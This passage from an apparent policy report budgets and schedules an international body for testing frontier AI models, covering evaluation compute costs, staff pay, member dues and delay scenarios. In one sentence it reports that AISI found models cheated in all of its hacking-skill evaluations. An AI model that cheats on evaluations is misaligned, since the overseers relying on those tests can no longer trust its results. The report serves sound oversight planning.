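| 3 | First joint test with national institutes, on open-weight models | 10 | 10 |
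| 4 | First test of a closed model, second session of members | 16 | 10 |
| 5 | First report on a closed model, preparation of the trial inspection | 20 | 12 |
| 6 | First trial inspection, third session, permanent staff rules | 24 | 12 |
| 7 | Report on the trial inspection | 28 | 12 |
| 8 | Fourth session and review | 28 | 12 |

The calendar works only if governments agree on the head and the senior posts before the founding meeting. The joint test can come as early as the third quarter because it uses open-weight models and national institutes would do most of the work. The trial inspection would take place at a public research computer, and six testers would spend two quarters on it.

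The interim rules have to be ready before the first closed model arrives. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, recommend three levels of disclosure from the first day: public ratings, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. Their proposal is for an American body, which could use American classification rules, but twenty governments would first have to agree on who may read the classified details.

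By the seventh quarter there are 28 testers and 12 other staff, a ratio of just over two to one. IFP expects between six and ten technical staff for each support employee, but a national centre can use its parent agency's lawyers and accountants, while an international body needs its own. The twelve would be the head, two lawyers, two accountants, two recruiters, two security officers, a buyer and two people to organise meetings.

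### What one evaluation costs

Computing costs depend heavily on how long an AI agent may work on each task, because developers charge by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a skilled person an hour, and billions for a week's work. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the estimated length of the hacking tasks that the best models can usually complete rose from about two hours of human work to 14 hours. A body that set a low token limit to save money would therefore report that models were safer than they are.

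In earlier hacking tests that capped each run at 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. At $60 for 50 million tokens, or about $1.20 per million, a billion-token run would cost around $1,200.

Repeating tests also costs money. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a public project called the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine benchmarks once. Eight runs of each would have cost about $320,000, or $35,600 per model. The repeats are worth paying for because, on one customer-service benchmark, an agent's score can fall from 60 per cent on a single run to 25 per cent when the agent has to succeed eight times in a row.

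A major evaluation of one model could therefore need this much computing:

| Part of the evaluation | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nine public benchmarks, eight runs each | $40,000 ÷ 9 × 8 | $35,600 |
| 80 hacking tasks, ten attempts each | 800 × $60 | $48,000 |
| 20 week-long tasks, five attempts each | 100 × $1,200 | $120,000 |
| Total | | $203,600 |

The $200,000 figure is precise enough because prices vary so much between models. One run of the GAIA benchmark cost between $7.80 and $2,829, depending on the model and the software around it.

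Staff cost about as much as computing. Eight testers working for six weeks add up to 12 staff months. They spend much of that time reading transcripts, which is hard to avoid because AISI found in July 2026 that models cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking skill.

The plan includes one major evaluation per quarter from the third quarter onwards, and these six evaluations cost $1.2 million in computing. Renting 32 AI chips for 18 months to run open-weight models costs $1.05 million at $2.50 per chip per hour. Building and trying out new tests costs $750,000, bringing the total to $3 million. IFP's rule of thumb, 8 per cent of staff and overhead costs, would give only about $0.9 million at UN pay, which looks too low for tests of week-long tasks. AISI's budget is a poor guide because the institute also has priority access to national computers worth more than £1.5 billion, and the UK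 government plans to guarantee it dedicated capacity.

Running evaluations and preparing the trial inspection would take 108 of the testers' 390 staff months. Most of the rest would go to building tests. IFP expects this work to shrink after the first wave, because it thinks finished tests can run for many years without major updates. That seems optimistic because the best models keep reaching top scores on existing benchmarks, so the plan keeps the test builders.

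### Two rates of pay

The plan budgets $16,000 a month per post, based on UN pay at the climate secretariat in Bonn. UNFCCC (2025) proposed 217 posts for 2026 and 2027 at €61.3 million, or about €141,000 per post per year. Adding the secretariat's standard 13 per cent charge for administrative support brings the cost to $15,300 a month. The plan uses a higher figure because a quarter of the secretariat's posts are clerical, and an evaluation body would have a smaller share of those.

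The same rate would be too low in New York. UNTalent's *HUMAN RESOURCES OFFICER* lists a salary of $159,743 to $205,956 for a mid-career UN professional there, or $13,300 to $17,200 a month before pensions, insurance and other costs.

The higher rate of $30,000 a month applies only to testers. It is based on IFP's estimate that a technical post at CAISI costs about $350,000 a year, including a salary of $195,200. IFP thinks team leaders would cost more. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested to Congress in July that CAISI recruit evaluators for "tours of duty". The higher rate would probably attract people from national institutes and research groups for a few years, but not many senior engineers from the leading developers.

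Both rates include some overheads that also appear elsewhere in the budget, so they are slightly too high.

### The two-year budget

All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Item | Calculation | UN pay | Higher pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 390 staff months at $16,000 or $30,000 | 6.24 | 11.70 |
| Other staff | 240 staff months at $16,000 | 3.84 | 3.84 |
| Computing | Evaluations, rented chips, new tests | 3.00 | 3.00 |
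| Meetings | Four sessions at $250,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trial inspection | Equipment, travel, outside evaluators | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Premises | Fitting out the host's building | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Security | Secure rooms, vetting, monitoring | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Subtotal | | 17.58 | 23.04 |
| Contingency | 15 per cent | 2.64 | 3.46 |
| Total | | 20.22 | 26.50 |

A session would cost $250,000, a figure based partly on UN estimates. The UN estimated $143,800 for the documents connected with one resolution in 2025, and $46,000 for videoconferencing and $5,900 for webcasting for another. These come to $195,700, and the remaining $54,300 would help delegates from poorer members to travel.

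Security costs $2 million, twice as much as fitting out the offices. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every leading developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Secure rooms and an isolated network cost $1 million, vetting 40 people costs $400,000, and 18 months of monitoring and practice attacks by outside experts cost $600,000.

The first year costs $8.0 million at UN pay or $9.4 million at the higher rate, and the second costs $12.2 million or $17.1 million. With an average of 25 testers, the second year costs $490,000 or $683,000 per tester. AISI spends up to $880,000 per technical employee, but its budget also covers grants and a much larger research programme.

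The biggest risk in the computing estimate is the price of tokens. If computing for the six evaluations cost three times the estimate, it would use up $2.4 million of the contingency. With staff paid at UN rates, that would leave almost nothing for other surprises.

Higher pay adds $6.3 million, or 31 per cent, to the total. That is good value if it fills posts that would otherwise stay empty, because the body pays for its building, security and meetings however many testers it has. Counting the whole budget, a month of a tester's time costs $68,000 at the higher rate and $52,000 at UN pay if every post is filled. But the cost at UN pay also rises to $68,000 if about a third of the testers' posts are empty. The chemical weapons secretariat filled only half of its new posts in its last months, so that many vacancies are quite possible. The founders should approve the higher rate from the start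 and return the difference to members if recruitment is easy.

### What each member pays

The members together pay 20 per cent of the UN budget, so each one's share of the new body's budget is five times its UN share. The UN shares below are round numbers for three imaginary countries.

| Member | Share of UN budget | Share of this body | Two years at UN pay | Two years at higher pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
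| Large payer | 6% | 30% | $6.07 million | $7.95 million |
| Middle payer | 0.6% | 3% | $607,000 | $795,000 |
| Small payer | 0.04% | 0.2% | $40,000 | $53,000 |

The higher rate costs a small payer about $6,300 a year. The large payer's extra bill is nearly $1 million a year, so the decision on pay would depend mostly on one or two finance ministries.

Relying on a single member for 30 per cent of dues also puts the budget at risk. Outlook Business' *UN Climate Body Budget Gets 10% Hike at Bonn Climate Talks* reports that late payments by China, the United States and other large payers forced the climate secretariat to cut costs and cancel some events. Capping any one share at 20 per cent would raise everyone else's dues by a seventh. The middle payer would owe about $87,000 more over two years if staff were paid at UN rates.

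Members would also have to fill a reserve, which is not in the budget because they would eventually get the money back. The climate secretariat keeps 8.3 per cent of a year's spending in reserve, or one month's worth. The same share here would be about $1 million, enough to replace the large payer's dues for just over three months. Covering that member's dues for the whole second year would take $3.7 million at UN pay rates.

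### If the mandate comes on time, late or never

The table assumes the body spends its whole contingency. If the last required ratification arrives, the body hires 30 trainee inspectors then, six months before the mandate begins. They cost $3.3 million at UN pay, including contingency.

| | On time, after year 2 | Two years late, after year 4 | Never, body closes after year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent at UN pay | $23.5 million | $49.0 million | $24.1 million |
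| Spent at higher pay | $29.8 million | $66.1 million | $32.7 million |
| Staff | 40, plus 30 trainees | 40, plus 30 trainees | A few people to close the accounts |
| Still useful | Nearly everything | Procedures, secure building, access agreements, recent tests | Published methods and results, trained people |

If the mandate arrives on time, the body has testers who have worked together for up to two years, but it has carried out only one trial inspection. The 30 trainees would not be ready to inspect a hostile company alone, so experienced testers would have to go with them for the first few months, which would delay some evaluations.

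Each year of a two-year delay costs $12.7 million at UN pay and $18.2 million at the higher rate, if the body keeps all 40 staff and holds one trial inspection a year. It might not keep them all, because the three-year contracts of the 26 people in post by the fourth quarter would end before the mandate arrived. The members should therefore decide on renewals at the review, a year before the earliest contracts end.

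Members could instead halve the staff during the delay, which would save $4.4 million a year at UN pay. But in the calendar above, the body takes a year to grow from 20 people to 40, so it would have to start hiring again long before the date was certain. Cutting the trial inspections would be less harmful, though it would save less than $600,000 a year.

The early tests would be of little use after a two-year delay. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, described 12 months as three generations of frontier models, according to Computer Weekly. At that rate, developers would release six generations during the delay.

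If the review concludes that no mandate is coming, members can close the body. Six months' compensation for 40 people would cost at most $3.8 million at UN pay or $6.2 million at the higher rate. The contingency would not cover either amount even if none of it had been spent, so the money would have to come from a separate closing fund.

Closing would probably be a mistake if developers were still cooperating. Only the trial inspection, 6 or 7 per cent of the two-year budget, prepares solely for verification. Without further trials, the body could keep testing models for $12.2 million or $17.6 million a year. AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, yet Transformer found that OpenAI and Anthropic, in their own reports on recent models, listed several vulnerabilities AISI had discovered. Developers evidently find such testing useful even when no law requires them to accept it.

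### Warning signs

- **Quarter 1:** Members leave the founding meeting with only an acting head. CAISI's director lost the job within days of his appointment in April 2026, his successor resigned after a few months, and the centre still had no permanent head in November, according to Associated Press.
- **Quarter 2:** The largest contributor has not paid. The head should then delay the next job offers. The UN had $1.586 billion in unpaid dues by December 2025, and its next budget abolished 2,900 posts, as IISD reports.
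- **Quarter 3:** Fewer than seven of the ten testers are in post. If the body is offering UN pay, members should approve the higher rate.
- **Quarter 4:** No developer has provided an unreleased model, or developers provide only versions with all safeguards on. CAISI often gets versions with fewer safeguards or none.
- **Quarter 5:** The report on the first closed model is finished but unpublished. The US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026.
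- **Quarter 6:** Models' scores are still rising when the token limit ends the test. The body is then underestimating them and needs more computing money.
- **Quarter 8:** No member government has used a result in a decision, and nobody has set a date for negotiating the mandate. CAISI apparently tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government had it taken offline, but Transformer reports that its findings had little influence on the decision.
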